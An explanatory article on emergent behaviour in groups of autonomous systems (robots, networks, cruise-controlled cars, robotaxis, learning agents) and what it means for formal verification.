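# Emergent behaviour from interacting autonomous systems and what it means for formal verification

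## What are emergent behaviour, learning systems and fault avoidance?

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody designed into any of the members and that is hard to predict by studying them individually. A traffic jam is an everyday example, since no driver sets out to cause one and studying a single car would not reveal it. Emergent behaviour now matters in practice because machines and programs that choose their own actions share roads, warehouses, markets and computer networks. Where lives or money are at stake, it would be useful to have proof that such a system cannot go wrong before anyone relies on it. Formal verification can sometimes provide this by showing, through mathematical proof or exhaustive search, that a description of the system has a stated property. The proof applies only to what the description covers, which may not include interactions between systems or what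 a system learns after the proof is complete.

### Autonomous systems and what they acquire

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes such systems as ones that "decide for themselves what to do and when to do it". Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, programs that set prices for online shops, and language model agents. A language model agent is a text-generating neural network with access to tools, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Much of the literature calls all of these systems "agents". A system's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, whether a programmer wrote the rule or the system learned it.

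*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) separates controllable actions, which a system chooses and performs, from uncontrollable ones, which originate in its environment. A driverless car controls its speed and steering but not the other vehicles, the pedestrians or the weather. When the environment includes other autonomous systems, the actions each one chooses are uncontrollable for the others. Autonomous systems that affect one another in this way form a group, even if they have different owners or goals.

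For example, two delivery robots, A and B, might reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides at the same moment. In each round, both simultaneously choose either "wait" or "enter". If one enters while the other waits, the one that enters gets through. If both wait, they choose again. If both enter, they collide, and this is the only unsafe combination. Each robot controls only its own choice, but whether they collide depends on both choices.

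A learning system is one whose behaviour changes with experience. Its acquired knowledge is whatever it has retained from that experience that affects its behaviour and that its designers did not write. The most familiar form is the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that if developers continue training a network on new data, nobody can guarantee that it will still give the same predictions for the old data. A language model agent can also acquire knowledge without any change to its weights, by keeping a memory file of notes that it writes during one task and reads during the next. It may also retrieve documents from an outside store, in which case its behaviour can change when somebody else edits the store.

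Estimates of other systems count as well. After thirty meetings at the doorway, robot B might estimate that A usually goes first. Designers of agents have long allowed for such information. Fisher and colleagues use the belief, desire and intention approach, in which an agent's beliefs are its information about itself, other agents and its environment. They acknowledge that this information is probably incomplete and possibly wrong. Sifakis goes further and arranges all of an agent's functions, from perception to planning, around a long-term memory of evolving knowledge.

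The broad definition matters in practice because an engineer who freezes a network's weights may treat the system as fixed when other kinds of acquired knowledge can still change. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, lists acquired knowledge among the desirable capabilities of an autonomous system because it reduces uncertainty about new situations.

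### Weak and strong emergence

Darius and colleagues follow the usual definition of emergent behaviour as macro-level behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the micro-level behaviour of the individual components, because it arises through their interaction. The definition is ambiguous, since "nobody can deduce" might mean that the deduction is impossible or only that it is laborious.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, while others doubt that there are any. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic", because the whole would have a power over its parts that does not come from the parts. He also complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, which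 were about twenty-five years old when he wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, clear empirical evidence for strong emergence is still lacking. Nothing known about robots or trading programs requires strong emergence to explain it.

Bedau defines weak emergence for systems made of parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. The system's external conditions are its starting state and anything that later comes in from outside. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result.

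The standard illustration of emergent behaviour is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. The only rules are that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Yet a pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, expands for a long time, scattering debris and producing smaller patterns that travel away across the grid. The only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, which shows that the growth stops after 1,103 steps.

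Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for anything unexpected given the principles of the lower level. This definition depends on the observer, and the computer scientist John Rushby makes the observer central in *On Emergent Misbehavior*. Rushby holds that emergence is relative to our current theories of how a whole's behaviour comes from its parts, so weak emergence reflects a gap in those theories. On this view, qualities are "emergent until we learn how to explain" them. For example, traffic jams look emergent when the model describes cars that drive freely. With an added rule that in heavy traffic a fast car cannot overtake a slow one and must brake, the jam follows from the model. Rushby calls behaviour that follows straightforwardly from the parts "resultant".

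Bedau had already rejected this reading, arguing that the need to simulate does not come from anyone's ignorance, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues also want a definition that does not depend on the observer. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, which is about groups of independent computer-controlled machines, they call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if it is of a new kind compared with anything the parts do in isolation, whether or not science can explain it.

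Kopetz and colleagues give the example of deadlock in a seat reservation program. Each booking has to lock two records, one for the money and one for the seat, and only one process at a time can hold a given lock. Type A processes lock the money record first, and type B processes lock the seat record first. Any number of processes of the same type can run together for ever. If the two types run together, an A process may eventually hold the money lock and wait for the seat lock while a B process holds the seat lock and waits for the money lock. Both then wait for ever. No process halts for ever when it runs alone, so Kopetz and colleagues count deadlock as emergent, although computer scientists have been able to explain it fully since about 1970. By Rushby's test, deadlock became resultant once they could explain it.

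The two views differ partly in terminology, but they are compatible and both are useful for verification. On Rushby's view, when a group surprises its designers, they should look for the rule or interaction missing from the model and add it. On Bedau's view, even a complete set of rules may offer no shortcut to predicting the group's behaviour. The rules of the Game of Life are complete, for example, but one must still run it to see what happens. On both views, the group's behaviour follows from its members, their interactions and their surroundings, if one could write all of them down. Any attempt to verify a group depends on that premise, which strong emergence would make false.

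### Faults, errors and failures

Not all emergent behaviour is harmful. Engineers already have a vocabulary for the harmful kind, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). In this vocabulary, a system is anything that interacts with other things, and those other things (machines, programs, people, the physical world) are its environment. A failure is an event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, which includes its stored information and physical condition, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

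Suppose dirt covers robot B's camera. The dirt is a fault. While no robot is opposite, B's record "no robot opposite" happens to be right, so the dirt does no harm and Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant. When robot A arrives, B's record becomes wrong, which is an error. If B relies on that record and enters while A is also entering, the collision is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, since B might, for instance, have chosen to wait for some other reason.

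The chain can continue from one system to another. Avižienis and colleagues explain that a component's failure is an external fault for the systems that depend on it, and may cause errors and failures in them. For example, when a robot fails by breaking down in the doorway, the blocked doorway is an external fault for every robot queuing behind it.

They also note that a service can fail either because it departs from its specification, the written statement of what it should do, or because the specification describes the task badly. This distinction is important for groups. If A and B are both instructed to give way to any robot opposite, they will stand there until somebody intervenes, even though neither robot is broken and each is following its instructions. The fault is in the instructions, which were written without considering what happens when two robots that both give way meet. Rushby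 traces such cases to ignorance about interactions.

Engineers have four means against faults. The table gives each with an example from the doorway.

| Means | Aim | At the doorway | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keep faults from getting in | Design one right-of-way rule for all robots | Fault avoidance |
| Fault removal | Find faults and correct them | Check the two robots' rules together before delivery | Fault avoidance |
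| Fault tolerance | Avoid failure although faults are present | Fit a brake that acts when another robot is too close | Fault acceptance |
| Fault forecasting | Estimate how many faults there are and what they will do | Estimate how often two robots will block each other in a year | Fault acceptance |

Fault avoidance means aiming for a system without faults, while fault acceptance means living with a system that has some. Avizienis and colleagues treat the two as complementary. They observe that people rarely if ever achieve any of the four aims completely, so a dependable system needs all of them together.

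Formal verification is a form of fault removal, which is part of fault avoidance. Fault removal during development has three steps. Verification checks whether the system has the required properties, and if it does not, diagnosis and correction follow. Engineers must then verify the system again, because the correction may have introduced new faults. Testing verifies a system by running it, while formal methods verify the system or a model of it without running it. Fault avoidance overlaps a little with fault tolerance, because engineers can verify a means of fault tolerance such as an emergency brake. Avižienis and colleagues also warn that the specifications against which engineers check a system are likely to contain faults, and this warning applies to every proof.

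### What a formal proof establishes

Three things go into a formal verification. The model is a mathematical description of the system. The property is a precise statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do. The environment assumption is what the proof takes for granted about everything outside the system, including the other systems. Writing M for the model, E for the assumption and φ for the property, the result has the form

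M ∥ E ⊨ φ

which reads: M, running alongside any environment that behaves as E describes, has property φ. Farrell and colleagues describe the same pattern as the assumption/guarantee style, in which the system assumes that some properties hold and guarantees others in return. If the real environment breaks the assumption, the theorem remains true as mathematics, but the engineer can no longer conclude anything from it about the machine.

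There are two main ways to get such a result. In model checking, a program starts from the model's initial state and follows every step the model allows until it has covered every reachable state. If it finds a violation of the property, it returns the run that led there, called a counterexample, which shows the engineer where to look. The work is automatic, though the number of states can become enormous. Fisher and colleagues apply the method to the agent's actual program by running it on a modified Java virtual machine that explores all its executions, so nobody has to build a separate model of the program first.

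In theorem proving, a person, usually with the help of software, derives the property from the description by logical deduction, and the software checks each step. The method does not search through individual states, so it can handle models with infinitely many of them, such as a rule that has to work for any number of robots. However, it takes more human skill and time than such a search.

Neither method overcomes the weakness of the model. Fisher and colleagues concede that no model of the real world can be exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. They therefore verify an agent's choices rather than the outcomes, aiming to show that the agent never deliberately picks an option it believes to be unsafe. Such a proof would rule out robot B entering the doorway while believing that A is about to do the same, but B could still enter because of a false belief. The proof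 would help an investigator tell recklessness from bad information, but it is narrower than a guarantee that the robots will not collide.

### Proving the doorway safe

For the two robots, the stronger claim is within reach. The safety property is that both robots are never inside the doorway together. The progress property is that each robot eventually passes. Temporal logic, a logic with symbols for time, makes both exact. Write G for "at every moment from now on", F for "at some moment, now or later", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Let inA be true while robot A is in the doorway and passedA be true from the moment A has got through, and likewise for B. Then:

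Safety: G ¬(inA ∧ inB)

Progress: F passedA ∧ F passedB

Safety and progress correspond to Sifakis's distinction between invariant goals, which a system must always respect, and transient goals, which it reaches and can then set aside. A system needs both, since two robots that never move are safe but make no progress. The two properties also fail in different ways. A collision happens at a definite moment, but a failure of progress does not, so a model checker has to demonstrate it with a run that loops back to the same state forever without any robot getting through.

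Now each robot follows a fixed rule. Robot A enters whether or not there is a robot opposite, and robot B enters only if there is none. In the first round, A enters and gets through while B waits. In the second round, no robot is opposite B, so B enters and gets through as well. The model reaches only three states (neither has passed, A has passed, both have passed), and the robots are never inside together in either round. The search is complete after two rounds and proves that both properties hold.

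Even at this size, the proof assumes that B's sensors correctly detect whether A is there, that a robot entering alone always gets through in that round, and that no person or third robot uses the doorway. It also depends on which combination of rules the two robots follow.

| Rule of robot A | Rule of robot B | Never both inside | Each eventually passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | Give way | Holds | Holds |
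| Give way | Give way | Holds | Fails: both wait for ever |
| Go first | Go first | Fails: they collide | Fails |

Either rule takes a solitary robot through an empty doorway without trouble, so every robot would pass a test on its own. A fixed rule for this doorway specifies one of two actions for when there is a robot opposite and one of two for when there is none. That makes four possible rules, and sixteen ways of assigning them to A and B. Four of these satisfy both properties, four end in a collision, and in the other eight at least one robot waits for ever. We therefore can't say whether B's rule is good until A's is specified. In any proof about B alone, A's rule is part of the environment assumption, which holds only as long as A keeps to that rule, and a learning robot might change it.

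## How can systems that each work correctly cause harm together?

An engineer can check every combination of rules for two delivery robots at a doorway. This is rarely possible for larger groups, which can go wrong even if no member learns anything and engineers have proved a good deal about each one. Rushby says this can happen because the engineers left out a requirement that mattered or didn't consider an interaction that occurred.

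### Requirements nobody stated

Engineers can verify every component and prove that the assembled system has properties P, Q and R, yet the system may still violate a property S that they never wrote down. Rushby points out that trying to prove S would have exposed the problem, so the proof method is not at fault. The hard part is thinking of S, which may require terms that only make sense for the whole system. For example, a driverless car must not collide with anything, but "collision" can't be defined in terms of the brake controller alone.

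The same thing can happen at the robots' doorway. With thirty robots, safety and progress can both hold while the queue stretches back across a fire exit. An engineer who thinks about one robot at a time can miss the requirement "Keep the queue clear of the fire exit", because a queue only forms when there are several robots.

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul predicted that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widely distributed. He called for research into its causes and for better tools to anticipate, detect and diagnose it. Rushby notes that most of Mogul's examples involve a loss of performance or fairness rather than outright failure.

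In *11/3 Reviews* (2009), Gomez and other students on a Brown University course discuss the paper and mention Ethernet capture, among other cases. Computers on an early Ethernet network shared a single cable. If two transmitted at once, the messages collided, and each computer waited a random number of short time slots before trying again. It picked 0 or 1 slots after the first collision, 0 to 3 after a second collision with the same message, 0 to 7 after a third, and so on. Once the message got through, the computer went back to the shortest range for its next one. The rule is sensible for each computer, because repeated collisions suggest a busy cable.

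Now suppose computers A and B both have a lot to send. They collide, and A gets through first. When A's next message collides with B's second attempt, A picks from two waiting times and B from four. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A has the shorter wait in five, B in one, and they tie in two. If A wins and they collide again, B has to pick from eight waiting times, and A has the shorter wait in thirteen of the sixteen combinations and B in one. A can therefore hold the cable for a long time, even though both computers follow the rule exactly. The missing requirement is fairness, which applies only to computers considered together.

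Gomez objects that software, unlike an ant colony, has an author who usually sees the whole system, so failing to predict its behaviour is "not conceptually different from just building a buggy system". The objection has some merit, since an engineer can change the waiting rule once somebody asks for fairness. But nobody would have discovered the fairness problem by testing a single computer. The objection also assumes that an author can see the whole system, which may not be true when its parts belong to different owners.

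Another student in the thread says Mogul distinguished emergent misbehaviour from chaos. A chaotic system reacts strongly to tiny changes in its inputs, while a system with emergent misbehaviour can settle into the same unexpected steady state for a wide range of inputs. Testers who simulate the whole group would then be likely to find such a failure, because many starting points lead to it.

### Interactions nobody considered

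For the second route, Rushby imagines three components. Engineers prove that A running with B has property P, and that A running with C has property Q:

A ∥ B ⊨ P  and  A ∥ C ⊨ Q

They then run all three together, and P fails:

A ∥ B ∥ C ⊭ P

C may satisfy Q, but it affects how A and B interact in a way nobody allowed for. The proof of P relies on an assumption about the environment, perhaps an unwritten one, that C violates.

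One of Rushby's examples is feature interaction in telephone systems, where optional services on the same network interfere with one another. Suppose a parent uses call barring to ensure that the home phone never gets connected to a premium-rate number, and a neighbour forwards their own calls to that number. A child can then reach the number by dialling the neighbour. Call barring correctly allows the call to the neighbour, and call forwarding correctly redirects it, but the home phone still gets connected to the premium-rate number, which violates the property that the parent set up call barring to ensure.

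Engineers could repair this case by making call barring check the final destination as well. Finding all such cases is harder. A network with 20 optional services has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a check of every pair could still miss a conflict that occurs only when three services interact.

The components may even belong to different engineering disciplines. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a network arranged as a tree, in which a message for everybody travels up to the root and back down. One cable lacked a terminator, the part that absorbs signals, so messages reaching its end bounced back. The nearest node treated each reflection as a new message on its way up and forwarded it to the root, which sent it down again. The cycle repeated as fast as the network could carry the message. Someone responsible for the wiring that caused the reflections would have little reason to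 study the routing software that handled broadcasts, and vice versa.

Rushby also lists the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. An automatic collision avoidance system told one crew to climb and the other to descend, while an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. The first crew obeyed the controller, the second obeyed the automatic system, and both aircraft descended. Either the controller or the automatic system alone would probably have kept them apart. According to Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines because smaller components certified separately might interact in unforeseen ways.

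### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

Some interactions are harmless between two systems but become dangerous when many systems repeat them. London's Millennium Footbridge, another of Mogul's cases, swayed slightly when it opened, and pedestrians who adjusted their steps to keep their balance pushed it further sideways. This had a noticeable effect only when a crowd was crossing.

Adaptive cruise control can produce a similar effect. It accelerates and brakes to keep a car at a chosen distance behind the car ahead, so if the first car in a line slows briefly, each car behind it slows in turn. The line is string stable if each car slows slightly less than the one ahead did, because the disturbance then fades. If each car slows slightly more, the disturbance grows, and this string-unstable line can develop a phantom traffic jam, which has no visible cause.

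A car's gain, g, is the dip in its speed divided by the dip in speed of the car ahead. If the first car slows by d, the nth car behind it slows by d × gⁿ. The table shows the results for an initial dip of 1 metre per second.

| Cars behind the first | Dip with a gain of 0.9 | Dip with a gain of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 10 | 0.35 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 20 | 0.12 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 30 | 0.04 m/s | 17.4 m/s |

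The two systems would feel almost the same to a passenger in the first following car. Thirty cars back, one line has absorbed the disturbance, but in the other a driver has to slow by more than 60 kilometres per hour.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe a following car with an equation that, apart from a sensor delay, has this form:

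acceleration = k₁(s − η − t·v) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, η is the gap the car keeps at a standstill, t is the time gap it aims for, v is its own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The first term corrects the gap and the second corrects the difference in speed. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each. If one leaves out the delay, some algebra shows that no disturbance can grow provided that

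k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2

In one example from Gunter and colleagues, t is 1.5 seconds and k₁ and k₂ are both 0.2. The left-hand side is then 1.05, so the line is unstable. The gain depends on how quickly the speed fluctuates, and for this car it peaks at about 1.12, for fluctuations that repeat about every 21 seconds. Yet the car is well behaved by itself, since it settles at the correct gap behind a car at constant speed. Either lengthening the time gap to about 2.3 seconds or raising k₂ to about 0.52 would satisfy the condition, though the longer gap would mean fewer cars fit on the road.

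Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove a set pattern of speeds, such as alternating between 55 and 49 miles per hour and holding each speed for at least 30 seconds, while the test car followed under adaptive cruise control. Satellite receivers recorded the position and speed of both cars. The researchers could not see the manufacturers' code, so they chose the values in the equation that best reproduced each car's recorded speeds, then checked the fitted equation for string stability. The tests covered more than 1,200 miles of driving, and the fitted equations were string unstable for all seven cars.

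They confirmed the result for one common model by driving seven identical cars behind a lead car. When the lead car slowed by 6 miles per hour, the drop in speed grew to 25 miles per hour by the end of the line, and the last car's cruise control disengaged. If every following car amplified the drop equally, it grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car.

For the other six models, the finding depends on how well the fitted equation describes the car. It also applies to 2018 cars, whose manufacturers may since have changed the software. A string unstable system does not amplify every disturbance. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) described an earlier test of a 2015 luxury electric car. They found instability at both the shortest and the longest following distance, but calculated that moderately long lines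 of such cars would still damp some disturbances. Automation can also make traffic more stable. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment on a ring-shaped track in which a single autonomous car smoothed out the stop-and-go waves of the human drivers around it.

The road tests needed only two cars to diagnose a problem that appears in a long line. If no car in the line ever has a gain above 1, no disturbance can grow, so engineers can turn the group requirement that disturbances not grow into a limit on each car's gain. But somebody must first state the group requirement, and testing only whether a car keeps a safe distance will not reveal it.

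### Capabilities that are harmless apart

The cars in that line all do the same thing, but different systems can also be dangerous together because each has something the other lacks. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) analyses this mathematically for AI agents that complete tasks by combining tools.

In Spera's framework, a capability is something a system can do, such as querying a database or sending a message. Rules specify which capabilities unlock others, and a rule may require several capabilities at once. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set obtained by starting with A and applying the rules until they add nothing new. Some capabilities are forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them. Spera proves that two sets can each be safe while their union is not.

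The proof is an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. Then:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

For instance, u₁ might be reading confidential customer records, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f leaking the records. An agent with only one of the first two capabilities cannot leak the records. But if one agent can read them and pass text to another that can send messages, the two can leak them together. The argument depends on the joint rule, because if every rule needed only one capability, the two agents could reach nothing together that one of them could not already reach alone.

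Spera admits that the logic is old. Computer scientists have long known that rules with several conditions behave in this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain more. Spera applies the idea to agents built from many tools, and concludes that checking the components separately gives no formal guarantee about the combined system.

Despite the theorem, a group can be checked quickly if the rules are known. An engineer can pool the members' capabilities and compute the closure, in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule set. The same procedure can test whether a set of capabilities is minimally unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but would become safe if any one capability were removed. This test is also fast, needing one run for the full set and one for each set with a capability left out, although Spera claims that the problem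 belongs to a class with no known fast solution. Listing every minimally unsafe set can take much longer, since their number can grow exponentially. The bigger practical obstacle is writing down the rules, because they will omit any combination that nobody thought of, which is Rushby's second route again.

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, to see how common joint dependencies are. At least one step needed several capabilities together in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench).

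But a joint dependency is not harmful in itself. In Spera's example, an agent planning a trip to Paris needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight, and nobody would want to prevent that. Spera accepts that the figures do not show that any safety incident occurred. The figures also come from tasks that use several tools, so they do not measure how often separate agents, each with limited permissions, could combine to do something forbidden.

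The count is also uncertain, because an automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a tenth of those records largely agreed with each other, but Spera concedes that the automatic rule might still over- or undercount, and planned checks on two further benchmarks were still pending. The 42.6% is best taken as evidence that the kind of rule the theorem needs is common in practice, but we can infer little from it about how often such rules lead to harm.

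### Many systems that need the same help at once

A group can also fail because its members depend on something that cannot serve them all at once. People who plan a shared resource, such as a charging station or a help desk, often assume that requests will arrive at different times, but interaction between the systems can make those requests coincide.

Router synchronisation, which Rushby cites from Mogul's paper, is an example. Routers, the machines that direct traffic on a network, may send one another updates at regular intervals. Suppose each router restarts the timer for its next update only after it has dealt with any updates that arrived while it was sending its own. Two routers whose updates overlap will then finish and restart their timers together, so they stay in step. Other routers join them, and traffic that engineers expected to be spread out arrives in bursts.

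Out-of-date information can have a similar effect. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) studies groups in which everybody makes a reasonable choice based on delayed reports. Suppose a warehouse has two charging stations and a display of their queues that updates every ten minutes. If the display shows a shorter queue at the first station, every robot that needs charging in the next ten minutes goes there. The display then shows a long queue at the first station and none at the second, and the robots all switch. Klein and colleagues explore the unusual remedy of selectively misinforming the group. If some robots see the wrong queue lengths, the robots will no longer all choose the same station.

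An outside event can also make the requests coincide. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis in the city. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution soon after it began operating, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

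Waymo (2026) later gave the state regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections for them. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Over the whole period, it recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, although some had other causes, such as congestion or the behaviour of other drivers.

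A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars share ten assistants, who together answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day the fleet makes 8 requests a minute and few cars wait. In a power cut each moving car asks five times as often, so the fleet initially makes 40 requests a minute. The queue grows until 400 cars, half the fleet, are standing still and the rest make only 20 requests a minute. Each request then takes about 20 minutes to reach an assistant. A fleet of 80 cars in the same power cut would make only 4 requests a minute, and the checks would appear to work.

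Each car can therefore follow a cautious and defensible rule while the fleet blocks the streets. In a formal proof, the rule works under the environment assumption E that an assistant answers promptly, but E becomes false when enough cars follow the rule at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

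The overload then spread to another shared resource, Waymo's hotline for the emergency services. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, published a summary of a city hearing that records Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and that one of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. It also reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

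A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School describes some stopped robotaxis blocking others, so that clearing the street could require moving certain cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car as independent is poorly suited to working out that order.

It is hard to say how much of the disruption the cars caused, because the power cut also caused congestion and the transport agency says it cannot easily separate the two effects. The agency also thinks its records undercount the incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo has an interest in presenting the event as exceptional, but the company itself made the central claim, that simultaneous requests exceeded the supply of remote help, even though it reflects poorly on the company.

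Waymo told the regulator that it now has alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Both measures use information about the whole fleet that no single car had. There are still few remote assistants relative to the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, although Waymo says it can add more when demand rises.

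A remedy for power cuts would not cover other events that could affect every car at once. The transport agency mentions earthquakes and communications failures, and wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (ABC7 San Francisco, July 2026) reported that the city's mayor had asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies. He made the request after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. That gridlock may have had quite different causes.

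## What changes when the systems learn from one another?

The cars, routers and taxis described so far went wrong while following fixed rules, so engineers who know the rules can at least simulate the group. A group of learning systems is harder to predict because each one adjusts to others that are also adjusting.

### Learning from a partner that is also learning

In a fixed environment, a learning system can rely on the average rewards it has observed. Each action's average reward stays the same over time, so more experience gives a better estimate of it.

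Suppose robot A from the doorway example learns from rewards: 1 for getting through, −9 for a collision and 0 for waiting. If robot B enters with probability p, A's expected reward for entering is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

Entering therefore beats waiting only if p is below 0.1. While B enters in 5% of meetings, A earns 0.5 on average by entering, so it should enter. But B is also learning, and if it starts to enter 20% of the time, A's expected reward for entering drops to −1, although A's average from a hundred earlier meetings still makes entering look better.

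More generally, let u(a, b) be A's reward when A picks action a and B picks action b, and let qₜ(b) be the probability that B picks b in round t. The value to A of action a in round t, adding over B's possible actions, is

Vₜ(a) = Σ qₜ(b) × u(a, b)

The rewards u never change, but Vₜ can change whenever B's policy qₜ does. A's learning problem is then non-stationary, which means the quantity A has to estimate changes while A is estimating it. A partly causes this change, because B learns from what A does.

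*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) discusses how learning together affects Q-learning, a common method in which a program keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation. Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning program in a fixed environment will eventually find the best policy. No such general result exists for several programs that learn together. They may never settle on stable policies, and if they do, those policies may not be good responses to one another, so researchers can only run the programs and check afterwards.

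### Improvements that lead away from equilibrium

A simple game shows how learning can fail even when every step is sensible. Player one chooses a number x to make the product xy as large as possible, while player two chooses a number y to make it as small as possible. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone, is x = 0, y = 0.

Both players learn by gradient steps, so each moves its own number a little in the direction that helps it most. With a step size of h, the new values are

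x′ = x + hy

y′ = y − hx

If y stayed fixed, player one's step would change the product from xy to xy + hy², which is never worse for player one. If x stayed fixed, player two's step would change it to xy − hx², which is never worse for player two. But they move at the same time, and the squared distance from equilibrium becomes

x′² + y′² = (x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

The terms in 2hxy cancel, so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a per cent per step, so after 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far from equilibrium as when they started. They spiral outwards, completing a circuit roughly every 63 steps.

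Smaller learning rates slow the spiral but do not stop it. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the method diverges in this game at any learning rate, unless the players start exactly at equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that players who take turns updating stay within bounds but still do not converge.

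One remedy is for each player to anticipate the other's movement by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If both do this with h = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about half a per cent per step instead of growing. Adding a penalty of 0.05x² for player one and 0.05y² for player two can also work. Ordinary gradient steps then reduce the distance to about 61% of its original value after 100 steps. Both remedies require someone to control both players' learning rules or rewards.

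### Cycles and chaos

With infinitely small steps, the players in the xy game would circle the equilibrium for ever at a constant distance. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* studies this game under replicator dynamics, a standard description of learning in which actions that do better than average become more frequent. The players' probabilities of showing heads also move in closed loops.

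In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found that two players learning rock-paper-scissors can behave chaotically. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) describes the chaotic paths as finely interwoven with regular ones, so it is impossible to predict which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues point out that players who learn this way still get their equilibrium rewards on average in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

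Bielawski and colleagues prove a more worrying result for large populations whose interests are aligned. Imagine many drivers who choose between two roads each day, and suppose the travel times are equal when 60% take the first road. Let x be the share that takes it. If all drivers learn at the same rate a, their rule amounts to updating the odds of choosing the first road like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(−a(x − 0.6))

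When the first road is too busy, the odds of choosing it fall, and when it is too quiet, they rise. Starting from x = 70%, slow learners with a = 4 move to 61% the next day and 60.04% the day after. Fast learners with a = 20 go from 70% to 24%, then to nearly 100%, then to 13%. The fast learners all overreact together, even though they would all benefit from spreading out.

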